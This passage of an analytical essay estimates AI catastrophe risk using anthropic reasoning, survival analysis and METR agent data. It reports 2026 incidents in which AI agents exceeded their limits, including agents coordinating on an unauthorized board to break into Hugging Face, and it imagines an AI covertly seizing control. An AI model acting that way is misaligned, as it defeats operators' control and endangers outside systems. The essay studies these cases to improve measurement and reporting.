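| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 72 to 1 for 1/11 |

The argument for the anthropic shadow uses only the middle row. Thomas compares this to interpreting a medical test without considering how common the disease is. Taken together, the evidence supports using the observed frequency to estimate the risk, as it would for a coin.

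The general model in *Anthropic Shadow* leads to the same result. It has N occasions on which a disaster could happen, each with probability α, and each disaster is lethal with probability β. The probability that an observer exists and finds k past disasters is proportional to

α^k (1 − α)^(N−k) (1 − β)^k

The part containing α, the chance of a disaster on each occasion, is the ordinary formula for k heads in N coin tosses. If the observer starts with equal credence in every value of α and β, their estimate of α is (k + 1)/(N + 2), which is Laplace's rule, and lethality does not affect it. The estimate of β, the chance that a disaster is lethal, is 1/(k + 2), so it starts at a half and falls with each disaster that people survive. After ten occasions without a disaster, the estimated chance of a lethal disaster on the next occasion is 4 percent. After ten occasions with five disasters, all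 survived, it is 7 percent. If the model applied to AI, a history of contained accidents would imply a higher risk than a clean record of the same length, but less than twice as high.

### Self-sampling and self-indication

Philosophers disagree about what people can infer from their own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers in their world. Under the self-indication assumption, they should also treat their existence as evidence for worlds with more observers, in proportion to the number of observers in each world.

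Suppose the danger in the two-world example lasts only ten years, and equally many people live before and after it. As before, 184 of the 500 dangerous worlds and 495 of the 500 safer ones survive. Under self-sampling, someone who does not know whether they live before or after the danger gives 50 percent credence to being in a dangerous world. Under self-indication, they give it 41 percent, because dangerous worlds have fewer people on average. Once they learn that they live after the danger, both assumptions give 27 percent, as does the ordinary update.

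The two assumptions disagree when surviving worlds can have futures of different lengths. Suppose instead that the hazards last forever and the same number of people live in each year. The table shows the credence in the dangerous world, counting only people who live from year 0 onward.

| Safe years | Ordinary update and self-indication | Self-sampling | Strict anthropic shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
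| 10 | 27% | 84% | 50% |
| 20 | 12% | 59% | 50% |
| 50 | 0.7% | 4% | 50% |

Self-sampling favours the dangerous world early on because the safer world lasts about 1,000 years on average, so a random person in it would probably live much later than year 10. This is a version of the doomsday argument, which holds that people alive today are unlikely to be among the very first humans, so humanity probably has a shorter future than we would otherwise expect. Under self-sampling, credence in the dangerous world still falls as safe years pass, as it does in the ordinary update.

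The self-sampling figures also depend on which people the observer counts. If the observer includes people born before year 0, and they add the equivalent of 900 years at the later population size, the credence after ten safe years is 39 percent instead of 84 percent.

Self-sampling does produce the strict shadow under two further assumptions. The first is that so many inhabited worlds face the same hazard that some survive however high it is. The second is that observers compare themselves only with others at the same stage of history, none of whom has had a catastrophe. The self-sampling assumption doesn't require this narrow comparison, and it is hard to say what "the same stage" means for beings on another planet.

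Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and objective chance*, avoids the doomsday argument in a different way, starting from the philosopher David Lewis's principle that people should usually match their credences to the chances they know. Under this principle, if a world's hazard is 10 percent a year, the probability of 20 safe years in it is 14 percent, however many people would have lived in each case. Self-sampling can violate the principle when a chance event affects the number of people who ever live. Thomas would rather keep the link to known chances than settle what someone with no idea who they are should believe, and expects other philosophers to dispute this choice.

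*Anthropically blind*, a forum essay, objects that the shadow is reflectively inconsistent, meaning that people who planned ahead would decide not to reason that way. Suppose shelters are expensive and worth building only if the probability that the world is the dangerous one is above 30 percent. In year 0, people can work out that if they are alive in year 20, this probability will be 12 percent, so they plan not to build the shelters. If they believe in the shadow in year 20, they will use 50 percent and build them anyway, although nothing has happened that the plan did not allow for.

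Our survival so far does not lower the hazard in the dangerous world, so it does not support the stronger idea that selection will keep protecting civilization. A reader's comment under the forum post *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* (akarlin, 2025) calls this kind of belief magic under a new name.

### The natural extinction rate

Humanity's record is long enough to show how much correcting for selection would matter in practice. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from fossils showing that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. They assume that natural causes, including unidentified ones, have a constant combined extinction rate μ, so the chance of surviving this long is exp(−200,000μ). That chance is one in ten if μ is 1 in 87,000 a year and about one in a million if μ is 1 in 14,000. They conclude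 that the natural rate is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Starting the record with the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the probable limit to 1 in 870,000.

To test for observer selection, "An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" adds a second event, the point at which a species becomes able to study its own past. It then recalculates its limits on the yearly risk of natural extinction, assuming that this point came before extinction. In the simplest model, the ability arises by chance at a constant rate. However slow that rate is, the strict limit loosens only from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000, and the probable limit from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

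The correction is small because frequent extinctions would leave only observers who had developed early. Suppose species typically last 1,000 years and take a million years on average to develop science. The few that develop it before dying out will typically do so after about 1,000 years, so, unlike humans, they will have a short record of survival.

The result is different if science always takes a fixed time to develop, such as 195,000 years. Every observer's species has then survived at least that long, so the first 195,000 years are no evidence about the extinction rate. Two other models, in which science becomes more likely with time or requires several steps, approach this extreme when science is almost impossible early on. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find models this extreme implausible, because some communities in Africa had artwork and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years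 ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

They also check the limits against data that selection should affect much less. The highest median estimate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. All of these are consistent with an extinction rate below their limits.

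Thomas argues that the correction was unnecessary even in the fixed-time model. In that model, a species has to survive for a long time to become an observer, so becoming one is evidence of a low extinction rate. The corrected calculation leaves out this evidence, and including it cancels the correction and restores the original limits.

Thomas makes the same criticism of a 2005 note by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom on cosmic events that sterilize whole regions of space. To avoid the shadow, Tegmark and Bostrom relied on how late the Earth formed, because frequent sterilization would leave most observers on planets that formed early. They found, with 95 percent confidence, that such events happen at most once in 2.5 billion years on average. The uncorrected calculation gives a limit of once in 4.5 billion years. The choice of method changes the limits by less than a factor of two, except in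 the fixed-time model and models close to it.

### A long record and a new hazard

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress that their limits cover only risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. Suppose AI has carried a hazard of 5 percent a year for the past four years and none before that. This adds 0.2 to the cumulative hazard, which averages one in a million a year over 200,000 years, far below the limit of 1 in 87,000. A species with this recent hazard would still be about 82 percent as likely to reach the present as one without it.

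The same method applied to the four years alone gives a probable upper limit on the hazard of 0.58 a year, so those years rule out only very high hazards, even if survival counts fully as evidence. The dispute over the shadow therefore makes only a modest difference for such a short record. In the two-world example, four safe years lower the credence in the dangerous world from 50 to 40 percent on the ordinary view and leave it at 50 percent on the strict shadow view. The gap between the two views widens to 38 points by year 20.

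New hazards can be much larger than natural ones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite John F. Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even. If one in a thousand such wars caused extinction, the extinction risk that year would have been more than four times their strict limit on the natural rate.

### Catastrophes that leave observers

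The anthropic shadow is complete only for catastrophes that leave no observers. An irreversible loss of control over AI might leave most people alive, and even a catastrophe that kills a large part of humanity may leave observers. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, extinction would require eliminating virtually all humans in every environment they inhabit and leaving any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

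If some people would survive a catastrophe and recognize it, then finding that it has not happened is informative even for someone who believes in the shadow. Let Q again be the chance that observers remain. Among worlds that have observers at time t, the share with no catastrophe in their past is

e^(−ht) / (e^(−ht) + Q(1 − e^(−ht)))

A believer in the shadow would use this share in the Bayesian update, where the ordinary method uses e^(−ht). In the two-world example, 20 safe years then give these results:

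| Chance that a catastrophe leaves observers | Credence in the dangerous world |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 100% | 12% |

Someone who follows Thomas would put the credence at 12 percent in every row.

Observers need not be human. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that a machine whose ability to estimate a risk depended on that risk would also have to allow for selection. If AI systems outlived humanity, they could find human extinction in their records. Whether they should count towards Q depends on whether people may compare themselves with machines, and that choice is as arbitrary as the others about whom to count.

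Survivors might also fail to notice a catastrophe. If an AI system took irreversible control without revealing it, people would still be alive and would wrongly conclude from their clean record that no catastrophe had happened. The following years would look equally safe whether or not humans had lost control. Jill the Martian would have the same difficulty if she saw only what people on Earth saw, so replies to the anthropic shadow argument do not help here.

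Some evidence about hazards does not depend on anyone's survival. Ćirković and colleagues accept estimates of the risk that a star or black hole will hit the Earth, because these are based on knowledge of the solar neighbourhood rather than the Earth's history. For AI, the closest equivalent is controlled testing. Developers survive a contained test even if it finds dangerous behaviour, so a test that finds none is evidence whether or not our own survival counts as evidence. This holds only if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere.

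## Telling a real decline from an apparent one

A falling hazard may mean that conditions are improving, or only that the riskiest cases have already dropped out. Economists have tried to tell the two apart since around 1980, mostly with unemployment data. People who have been out of work for a year are less likely to find a job in the next month than people who have just lost one. Long unemployment may itself hurt their chances, because skills fade or employers become wary. Or the people who find jobs easily may have left the group early, leaving those whose chances were poor from the start. Economists call duration dependence true when a person's own chances change with time, and spurious when only the make-up of the group changes.

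### One curve, several explanations

Suppose the share of people still out of work after t months is 1/(1 + t/20). Half are still looking after 20 months, and the rate at which those still looking find jobs (the hazard) falls from 5 percent a month at the start to 2.5 percent in month 20. The curve would be the same whether everyone had this falling hazard or each person had a constant hazard, with hazards distributed exponentially across people around an average of 5 percent. A larger sample would trace the curve more precisely but would not show which explanation is right. *Duration Dependence and Heterogeneity* (2023), a study of laid-off workers, reaches the same conclusion for a general model of job seekers.

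Heckman and Taber, in *Econometric mixture models and more general models for unobservables in duration analysis*, give a version with Weibull curves. If everyone's hazard in a population falls with k below 1 and the average frailty is finite, there is a second population with exactly the same survival curve in which every hazard is constant. The frailties in this second population must be so unequal that their average is infinite, meaning the average of a sample keeps growing as the sample gets larger.

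Ridder and Verbakel, in *On the estimation of the proportional hazards model*, found that when analysts ignore hidden differences, the estimated hazard rises less, or falls more, than the true one. In *The Composition of Wage Differentials between Migrants and Natives* (2013), a plain Weibull fit to data on unemployed people suggested that their chances of finding work changed with time. Once the model allowed for hidden differences between people, k was no longer statistically different from 1.

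### Extra data that can separate them

One kind of extra information is a covariate, a recorded characteristic that raises or lowers the hazard. In *True and Spurious Duration Dependence*, Elbers and Ridder (1982) proved that covariates can distinguish a real decline from one caused by selection, which two other economists had argued was impossible. For example, suppose a training course doubles everyone's chance of finding a job, and job seekers without the course follow the curve above.

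| Month | Untrained, either explanation | Trained, if every hazard falls | Trained, if job seekers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 20 | 2.5% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| 100 | 0.83% | 1.67% | 0.91% |

If each person's hazard really falls over time, trained people find jobs at twice the rate of untrained people in every month. If the apparent decline comes from differences in employability, the gap nearly closes over time, because the most employable people leave the trained group faster than the untrained group. The gap in month 0, before any selection, gives the true effect of the course, and its later shrinkage shows how much selection has happened.

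This works only if the effect of the course lasts, because a benefit that wore off would also close the gap. The course must also be unrelated to people's hidden differences, and those differences cannot be too extreme. Elbers and Ridder require a finite average frailty, and *The Identifiability of the Proportional Hazard Model* (Heckman and Singer, 1984) gives alternative conditions. Without such a condition, selection can be impossible to detect from the data. For example, under one very unequal distribution of frailties, constant hazards with a true ratio of 2 between the groups produce the same data as Weibull hazards with k = 0.5 and a ratio of 1.41, and the gap never closes.

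Even when the theorems hold, the estimates can be poor. Heckman and Taber report that, under weak assumptions about frailty, the error in an estimate of k may shrink only with the logarithm of the sample size. Going from 100 cases to 10,000 would then halve the error, whereas at the usual square-root rate it would fall to a tenth. In their simulations, the estimates of k were good, but the estimates of the frailty distribution were not. That distribution matters a great deal for AI risk, because the long-run forecast depends on the credence given to hazards near zero.

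The other kind of extra information is a second observation of the same unit. With the curve above, half of all spells of unemployment last longer than 20 months. A quarter of people will have two such spells in a row if everyone has the same falling hazard, which restarts with each job loss, compared with a third if people have different constant hazards that they keep from one spell to the next. Proschan could detect selection in his aircraft data only because each air-conditioning system had failed repeatedly.

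Honoré (1993) proved in *Identification Results for Duration Models with Multiple Spells* that repeated spells can identify the hazard without any condition on how unequal the frailties are. Heckman and Taber add that this requires no covariates. But the length of the first spell must not itself affect the second. If it does, identification requires conditions like those in the covariate theorems.

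A second spell also lets researchers test the model. In a preliminary draft, Alvarez, Borovičková and Shimer (2015) tested whether each unit's hazard could be a fixed multiplier times a curve shared by all units. They used data on labour markets and price changes, with two observations per unit, and rejected the hypothesis. The theorems above assume much the same structure, so their conclusions about what the data can reveal depend on it.

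### AI agents on long tasks

The same problem has come up with AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, gives agents tasks and compares their results with how long skilled people take. Its original collection had 170 tasks. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, 66 are single-step tasks that take people up to 30 seconds, 97 are software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven are AI research tasks that take at least eight hours. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds 50% of the time.

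Survival analysis can describe these results if S(t) is the chance that an agent completes a task that takes a person t minutes. Nobody records when an agent goes wrong, so the curve comes entirely from comparing success rates on short tasks with those on different, longer tasks.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) fitted the simplest model, a constant hazard for each minute a task would take a human. Under this model the time horizon is a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent should therefore succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks about a third as long as its time horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, METR's figures were 15 minutes for 80 percent success and 59 minutes for 50 percent, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He suggested that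 long tasks consist of many steps, that failing any one of them ruins the attempt, and that agents rarely recover from mistakes.

The constant-hazard model fit people less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks that took an hour and a half, which under a constant hazard implies 6 percent success at 12 hours. Their actual success rate at 12 hours was still above 20 percent.

In a January blog post, Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to the same kind of data. He found k below 1 for every model, about 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading ones, and 0.37 for humans. He found this reassuring because it suggested that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it gets through the early part of a task. But he warned that task length and task difficulty are almost the same thing in these data. His Weibull curves also fitted no better overall than METR's log-logistic curves, as each type fitted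 better for seven models.

In February 2026, Ord abandoned the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* because k was significantly below 1 for every model. He noted that the values clustered around 0.6 and hardly changed as models improved.

The shape parameter k makes a large difference at success rates far from 50 percent. An agent with a 50 percent time horizon of one hour would complete 6 percent of four-hour tasks under a constant hazard (k = 1) and 20 percent with k = 0.6. But the longest tasks it could complete 99 percent of the time would take a person 52 seconds under a constant hazard and only 3 seconds with k = 0.6.

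Ord had pointed out the problem with this conclusion a year earlier, in a footnote to the 2025 paper. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, averaging over them would make the hazard seem to fall even if it were constant in every task. He did not return to this in February, although the warning applies to Hamilton's fits as much as to his own.

### What the curves leave open

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) states the warning precisely and devises a test. The paper is a single-author preprint dated November 2026, so it has not had the scrutiny of a published result. AI assistants did much of the derivation and wrote the code, and Zhao reports personally checking the proofs and results.

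Zhao gives each task a frailty, which represents how hard the task is for the agent, and assumes that all tasks' hazards have the same Weibull shape k. Under these assumptions, a Weibull curve fitted across tasks sets only a lower limit on k within tasks. A fitted value of 0.6 could come from tasks with k = 0.6, or from tasks with k = 1 or k = 2 if their difficulty varies widely enough. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and very unequal difficulty, the fitted k was 0.53, which is lower than Hamilton found for the leading agents.

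METR's log-logistic curve is

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success declines with length. Here the lower limit on k is β, which is 1 when the 80 percent horizon is exactly a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 and 59 minutes put it almost exactly there. So if its log-logistic curve is right, the hazard within tasks can be constant or rising but can hardly fall, whereas a Weibull fit with k below 1 leaves room for a falling one. Hamilton found that the data could not choose between the two kinds of curve.

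There is good evidence that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Zhao cites an analysis by the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian in which the agent either always succeeded or always failed in 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs at a task. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60 percent. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a forum post that models the difficulty of each task separately, concludes that METR's 80 percent horizons are wrong by a factor of about ten.

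### The repeated-run test

METR had each agent attempt most tasks several times, and these runs can play the part that repeated spells play in unemployment data. Zhao's test has four steps:

1. For each task, estimate the chance that two runs both succeed. If four of six runs succeeded, there are 15 possible pairs of runs, and in six of them both runs succeeded, so the estimate is 40 percent.
2. Fit one curve for the chance that a single run succeeds at each task length and another for the chance that two runs both succeed.
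3. Find how much longer a task has to be for a single run at it to be as unlikely to succeed as two runs at the original length.
4. Compare that factor with 2. A factor of 2 means a constant hazard, a smaller factor means a rising one, and a larger factor means a falling one.

If the hazard is constant, two one-hour tasks expose the agent to the same total hazard as one two-hour task. If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour of a long task is more dangerous than the first hour of a new one, so some single task shorter than two hours carries the same total hazard as two one-hour tasks.

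A task of length t with frailty Z has success probability exp(−Z(t/s)^k), where s sets the scale. Two independent successes have probability exp(−2Z(t/s)^k). This equals the probability of one success on a task 2^(1/k) times as long, because raising that factor to the power k gives 2. The factor is the same for every value of Z, so the equality still holds after averaging over tasks of unknown difficulty.

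For an agent with a horizon of one hour and β = 1, the chance of succeeding twice at a one-hour task is 33 percent if the hazard within tasks is constant and 41 percent if k = 2. The curves for single runs would be identical in both cases. Zhao also shows that a factor below 2 is evidence against a constant or falling hazard even if the true hazard does not have a Weibull shape.

### Results on METR's two datasets

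Zhao applied the test to both of METR's public releases, TH1.0 with 170 tasks and TH1.1 with 228. The releases share 155 tasks, so the newer one does not independently confirm the older one. No model in either release showed a statistically clear factor above 2. Zhao describes this as a failure to detect a falling hazard, which is weaker than evidence against one.

The strongest models, those with time horizons of at least 100 minutes, showed evidence of a rising hazard. In TH1.0, doing a one-hour task twice was about as hard as a single task of 71 to 82 minutes, which corresponds to k between about 2.2 and 4.1. The table gives the number of these models whose 95 percent interval included only values that indicate a rising hazard.

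| Runs and tasks included | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches of runs | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that METR timed people doing | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | not available | 0 of 6 |

The evidence in TH1.0 is fairly consistent. In TH1.1 it disappears when the analysis includes only tasks with timed human times or only tasks with estimated ones. This may be partly because smaller sets of tasks give wider intervals, but the estimates also change. Across all the models that Zhao could analyze, the median of 1/k is 0.66 with every task included, 0.78 with timed tasks only, and 0.98 with estimated times only, which is almost exactly what a constant hazard would give. Zhao suggests that errors in the human times or the mix of tasks could explain the difference, but has not established either.

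Zhao states the test's assumptions, but the data cannot verify them. Separate runs of the same task must be independent. If a server fault affected all the runs launched together, their outcomes would agree more often than they should, and the test would falsely indicate a rising hazard. The comparison of runs from different batches matters for this reason. A direct check for such correlation had little power. For the strongest TH1.0 models, it gave an estimate of 0.17 with an interval from −0.43 to 0.82, which includes the correlations of 0.57 to 0.77 that would be enough to remove the result.

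The test also requires the spread of difficulty to be the same at every task length, which is doubtful for a collection whose shortest and longest tasks come from different sources. And it requires the curve for single runs to be log-logistic, which Hamilton's comparison did not settle. Random errors in the human times would probably have the opposite effect and hide a rising hazard.

The interpretation of k depends most on the assumption that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. METR's data never include the same task at two lengths. If the assumption fails, k above 1 means only that the cumulative hazard of failure grows more than proportionally with the time a human needs for the task, perhaps because long tasks are disproportionately hard for agents from the start.

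METR (2026) also warns that time horizons differ by orders of magnitude between domains. Compared with those for software tasks, they are similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. The shape of the hazard in these data therefore applies mainly to software work.

So the claim that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on lacks support. There is some support for the claim that the best models in TH1.0 become more likely to fail, but it depends on several untested assumptions.

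### One history and no failures

Zhao could run the test because each agent attempted dozens or hundreds of tasks several times and both succeeded and failed at them. The record for AI catastrophe is a single history with no failures. Suppose it covers four years. The cumulative hazard over that time is 0.2 whether the annual hazard stays at 5 percent, falls steadily from 8 to 2 percent or rises steadily from 2 to 8 percent. In all three cases, the probability of no catastrophe is 82 percent, so the record gives no reason to prefer 5, 2 or 8 percent as the hazard at the end of the fourth year.

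A second spell is impossible, because an irreversible loss of control ends the process. Covariates do not help either, because using them would require comparing parts of the world with different hazards, and a catastrophe in one part is a catastrophe for all of them. Heckman and Taber describe another method, which compares failure rates before and after a covariate changes partway through a spell, as it might with a new safeguard or a pause in development. For AI catastrophe, both observed rates are zero so far.

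Smaller failures do repeat, which makes them the obvious substitute.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that their agents had exceeded their operators' limits. In the largest case, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unauthorized board, and about 700 took part in the intrusion. A United Nations scientific panel called this an early warning of loss of human control and asked for incident reporting like that in aviation and medicine.

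Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, collected 22 such incidents from January 2025 to September 2026. In 20 of them the agents had some effect outside their permitted limits. The list gives a month for most of the events and for every disclosure, and the two sets of dates tell different stories:

| Month of 2026 | Incidents that happened | Incidents disclosed |
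|---|---|---|
| April | 2 | 0 |
| May | 7 | 2 |
| June | 1 | 0 |
| July | 3 | 5 |
| August | 0 | 4 |
| September | 0 | 8 |

An analyst who used the dates of the events would see a hazard that peaked in May and then fell to nothing. With the dates of disclosure, the same incidents seem to become more frequent. (Bouke dates the Hugging Face case to May, when it had a precursor, whereas OpenAI's technical report on the incident puts the attack itself in July. Moving it would make the counts six for May and four for July.)

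Reporting delays probably explain most of the apparent fall. Three of the May incidents became public only in September, and so did one from October 2025. In another case, an agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June, the developer detected this on 11 August, and it became public on 24 September. Bouke's search ended two days later, so it would have missed most incidents from August and September even if they had been as common as in May.

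The reports also leave out exposure. Calculating a hazard requires knowing how many runs took place, how long they lasted and how often agents tried to exceed their limits without success. Bouke's model of a single run shows why the length matters. At each attempt an agent may complete the task, stop safely, escape its limits or carry on. Suppose it has a 1 percent chance of completing the task and a 1 percent chance of escaping at every attempt, and otherwise carries on. Then 9 percent of runs end in escape if the operator allows ten attempts, and 43 percent do if the operator allows a hundred, although the hazard per attempt is the same. Developers who give agents longer tasks would therefore see more incidents even if the agents behaved as before.

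Bouke splits the chance of escape at each attempt into the chance that the agent tries to exceed its limits and the chance that the environment lets it succeed. In one experiment that Bouke cites, an agent attempted prohibited actions in 82 percent of runs and carried them out in 41 percent. In the incident record, 19 of the 22 cases involved an open connection to the outside from an environment that developers had meant to isolate. Closing those connections would reduce both incidents and the actual hazard. But agents would be just as likely to try to exceed their limits, and a more capable agent might find another way out.

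Whether any model had ever solved a task is something like a covariate in these incidents. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's evaluation, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the unauthorized message board. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there. If developers published when in each run the misconduct began, separately for solvable and unsolvable tasks, analysts could look for the shrinking gap between the two groups that marks selection. The published figures include no timings, so they give a ratio of totals and don't show how the hazard changes.

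Bouke's audit has a single author, and its categories are not always clear-cut. When a second reader classified whether each task could have been done within the agent's limits, the two readings agreed in only 55 percent of cases. Most disagreements were about whether a report gave enough information to decide.

### From incidents to a catastrophe

The hazard of catastrophe depends on how often incidents happen and on the chance that each one is terminal. Even a complete and accurate incident record measures only how often they happen. If incidents became half as frequent but each became three times as likely to be terminal, the hazard would rise by half. Falling incident counts therefore imply a falling risk of catastrophe only if the chance that an incident is terminal stays constant, or at least rises by a smaller factor than the counts fall.

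The 20 incidents in which agents had outside effects provide little evidence about that share. If each had the same chance of ending in catastrophe, 20 without a catastrophe would rule out only a chance above about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Yampolskiy would reject even this limit, because he expects the share to grow as systems become more powerful. Aviation regulators can check whether near misses predict crashes, since both happen. No AI catastrophe has happened, so people have to argue for a link between incidents and catastrophes from how the incidents unfold.

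How an incident ended is useful here because it shows what kept a slip from becoming something worse. In 13 of Bouke's 22 cases, the report states that the agent carried on when it should have stopped or asked for help. Google's Gemini broke off each of its three intrusions after working out that it had reached a real system. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task and then tried seven more times to give up, but a misconfiguration prevented it from stopping. A count treats these cases as equal, although an agent that stops by itself suggests a lower terminal share than an agent that only an outside barrier can stop.

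### Data that would help

The experiment that could tell a real decline from an apparent one in agents has not been run, though it would take little work for what it would show. Zhao proposes giving agents the same task at several lengths, such as the first quarter, the first half and the whole of one project, with repeated runs at each length. Researchers could then see directly whether the second half is more dangerous than the first. They could also insert an error on purpose and see if the agent recovers, which would separate failures caused by hard tasks from failures caused by compounding mistakes.

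Recording each step of an episode is useful but does not replace observing the same agent over repeated episodes. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) follows agents through episodes of up to 20 steps, records the step at which each first claims a reward too early, and estimates a hazard for each step. The regression controls for model type and experimental conditions. Agents might still differ in other ways, which would make the hazard seem to fall from step to step, as it does for job seekers. Linking repeated episodes of the same agent would account for these differences.

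Developers' own tests rarely contain the data needed to tell a real decline from an apparent one. Of the 102 evaluations of agents that Bouke examined, 26 released at least some records of individual steps, and none released everything that the model of competing outcomes requires. Only 23 even partly distinguished attempts that the environment blocked from attempts that succeeded. In 79, running out of attempts counted as an ordinary failure, so nobody could work out how many agents were still at risk at each step.

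The most informative way to measure trends over time would be to keep the test fixed while the models change. Bouke suggests setting the strength of the barriers in advance, so that developers can report how often each model tries to get past them. If developers ran old and new models through the same tests, including some impossible tasks, changes in exposure, detection and reporting could not produce a decline. Successive models would also act as repeated observations of whatever they have in common, such as the difficulty of training an agent to stop. This would help distinguish lasting properties of this world, which would recur in every generation, from defects of particular models, which would come and go.

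For incidents outside tests, Bouke asks developers to report when the event happened, when it was detected and when it was disclosed, how many agents were involved, and whether the agent had a way to stop and used it. Analysts would also need the number of runs in which nothing went wrong, which only the developers know.

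## What a falling hazard implies for total risk

Total risk, the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, may stay at 100 percent even as the estimated hazard falls towards zero. The argument that catastrophe is only a matter of time assumes that the hazard never drops below some positive floor, but catastrophe is also certain if the hazard falls forever slowly enough. The estimated hazard can also fall through selection, as riskier worlds suffer catastrophes and drop out of the average, which leaves the hazard in our own world unchanged.

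### Why uncertainty raises expected survival

The person who gives equal credence to hazards of 10 and 0.1 percent a year has a 48 percent chance of reaching year 50, the average of the survival probabilities in the two worlds. Putting the average cumulative hazard into the survival formula would give only 8 percent.

The two answers differ because the curve exp(−H) flattens as H grows, so each extra unit of hazard costs less survival than the one before. For any curve that bends this way, Jensen's inequality guarantees that

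average of exp(−H) ≥ exp(−average of H)

The two sides are equal only if every world has the same cumulative hazard. The gap is small at first, with the two methods giving 95.2 and 95.1 percent after one year. It widens because the dangerous world can lower the correct survival probability by at most 50 percentage points, while its hazard keeps raising the average cumulative hazard. If the dangerous world had a hazard of 100 percent a year, the average cumulative hazard at year 50 would be about 25, and the naive answer would be about one in 70 billion, while the correct answer would still be 48 percent.

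*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum essay, applies the point to published estimates. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1 percent chance of extinction every year. At that rate, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. Someone who finds annual rates of 0.1 and 0.01 percent equally credible should put the chance of lasting 10,000 years at 18 percent. Using the average of the two rates instead would give 0.4 percent.

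### When the hazards still add up to certainty

Averaging raises survival at every date, but it does not guarantee that any survival is left in the long run. The long-run chance of survival is the average of exp(−H_w(∞)), the chance of surviving forever in each world w, weighted by the starting credences p_w:

**S(∞) = Σ p_w exp(−H_w(∞))**

A world with an infinite cumulative hazard contributes nothing to the sum, so S(∞) is above zero only for someone who gives some credence to worlds whose cumulative hazard is finite. That hazard has to include every route to catastrophe. *Principled Estimation and Prediction with Competing Risks* (2026), a statistics paper about things that can fail from several causes, gives the exact condition for its own model, in which survival tends to zero if and only if the hazard summed over all causes grows without limit. If the hazard from even one cause never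 falls below some positive level, catastrophe is eventually certain, however well people control the other causes.

The table compares five sets of beliefs. The gamma rows use the priors of the two observers who each started with an estimate of 5 percent a year.

| Beliefs about the yearly hazard | Survival to year 50 | Year 1,000 | Year 10,000 | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 5.05% | 8% | about 0 | about 0 | 0 |
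| 10% or 0.1%, equal credence | 48% | 18% | 0.002% | 0 |
| Gamma, a = 1, b = 20 | 29% | 2% | 0.2% | 0 |
| Gamma, a = 0.25, b = 5 | 55% | 27% | 15% | 0 |
| 10% or none, equal credence | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The aggregate hazard falls in every row but the first, but only the last row leaves any chance of surviving forever. Under a gamma prior, the aggregate hazard eventually falls as a/t, which is so slow that the cumulative hazard grows without limit. Once t is large, each doubling of t multiplies the survival probability by about 2^(−a), which is 0.5 for the first gamma observer and 0.84 for the second. The probability of catastrophe reaches 99 percent after about 2,000 years for the first observer and about 500 million years for the second. Both priors put a lot of credence on hazards close to zero but none on zero itself, so every world they allow has a constant, positive hazard and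 eventually a catastrophe.

The second and last rows are hard to tell apart for a long time. At year 50, their survival probabilities differ by about 2 percentage points, and their aggregate hazards are 0.17 and 0.07 percent a year. But long-run survival is 0 percent in the second row and 50 percent in the last, entirely because the last row replaces a hazard of one in a thousand with zero.

The 50 percent is a person's credence, not the chance of survival in either world, since catastrophe is certain in one and impossible in the other. If the dangerous world is the real one, the people in it have a 99 percent chance of catastrophe within 46 years, whatever they believe. The inevitability argument is therefore correct about any world with a hazard floor, but averaging changes the conclusion for someone who is unsure whether our world has one. If that person gives 90 percent credence to a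 floor and 10 percent to worlds with a total cumulative hazard of 0.1, their total risk is 91 percent, nearly all of it from the worlds with a floor.

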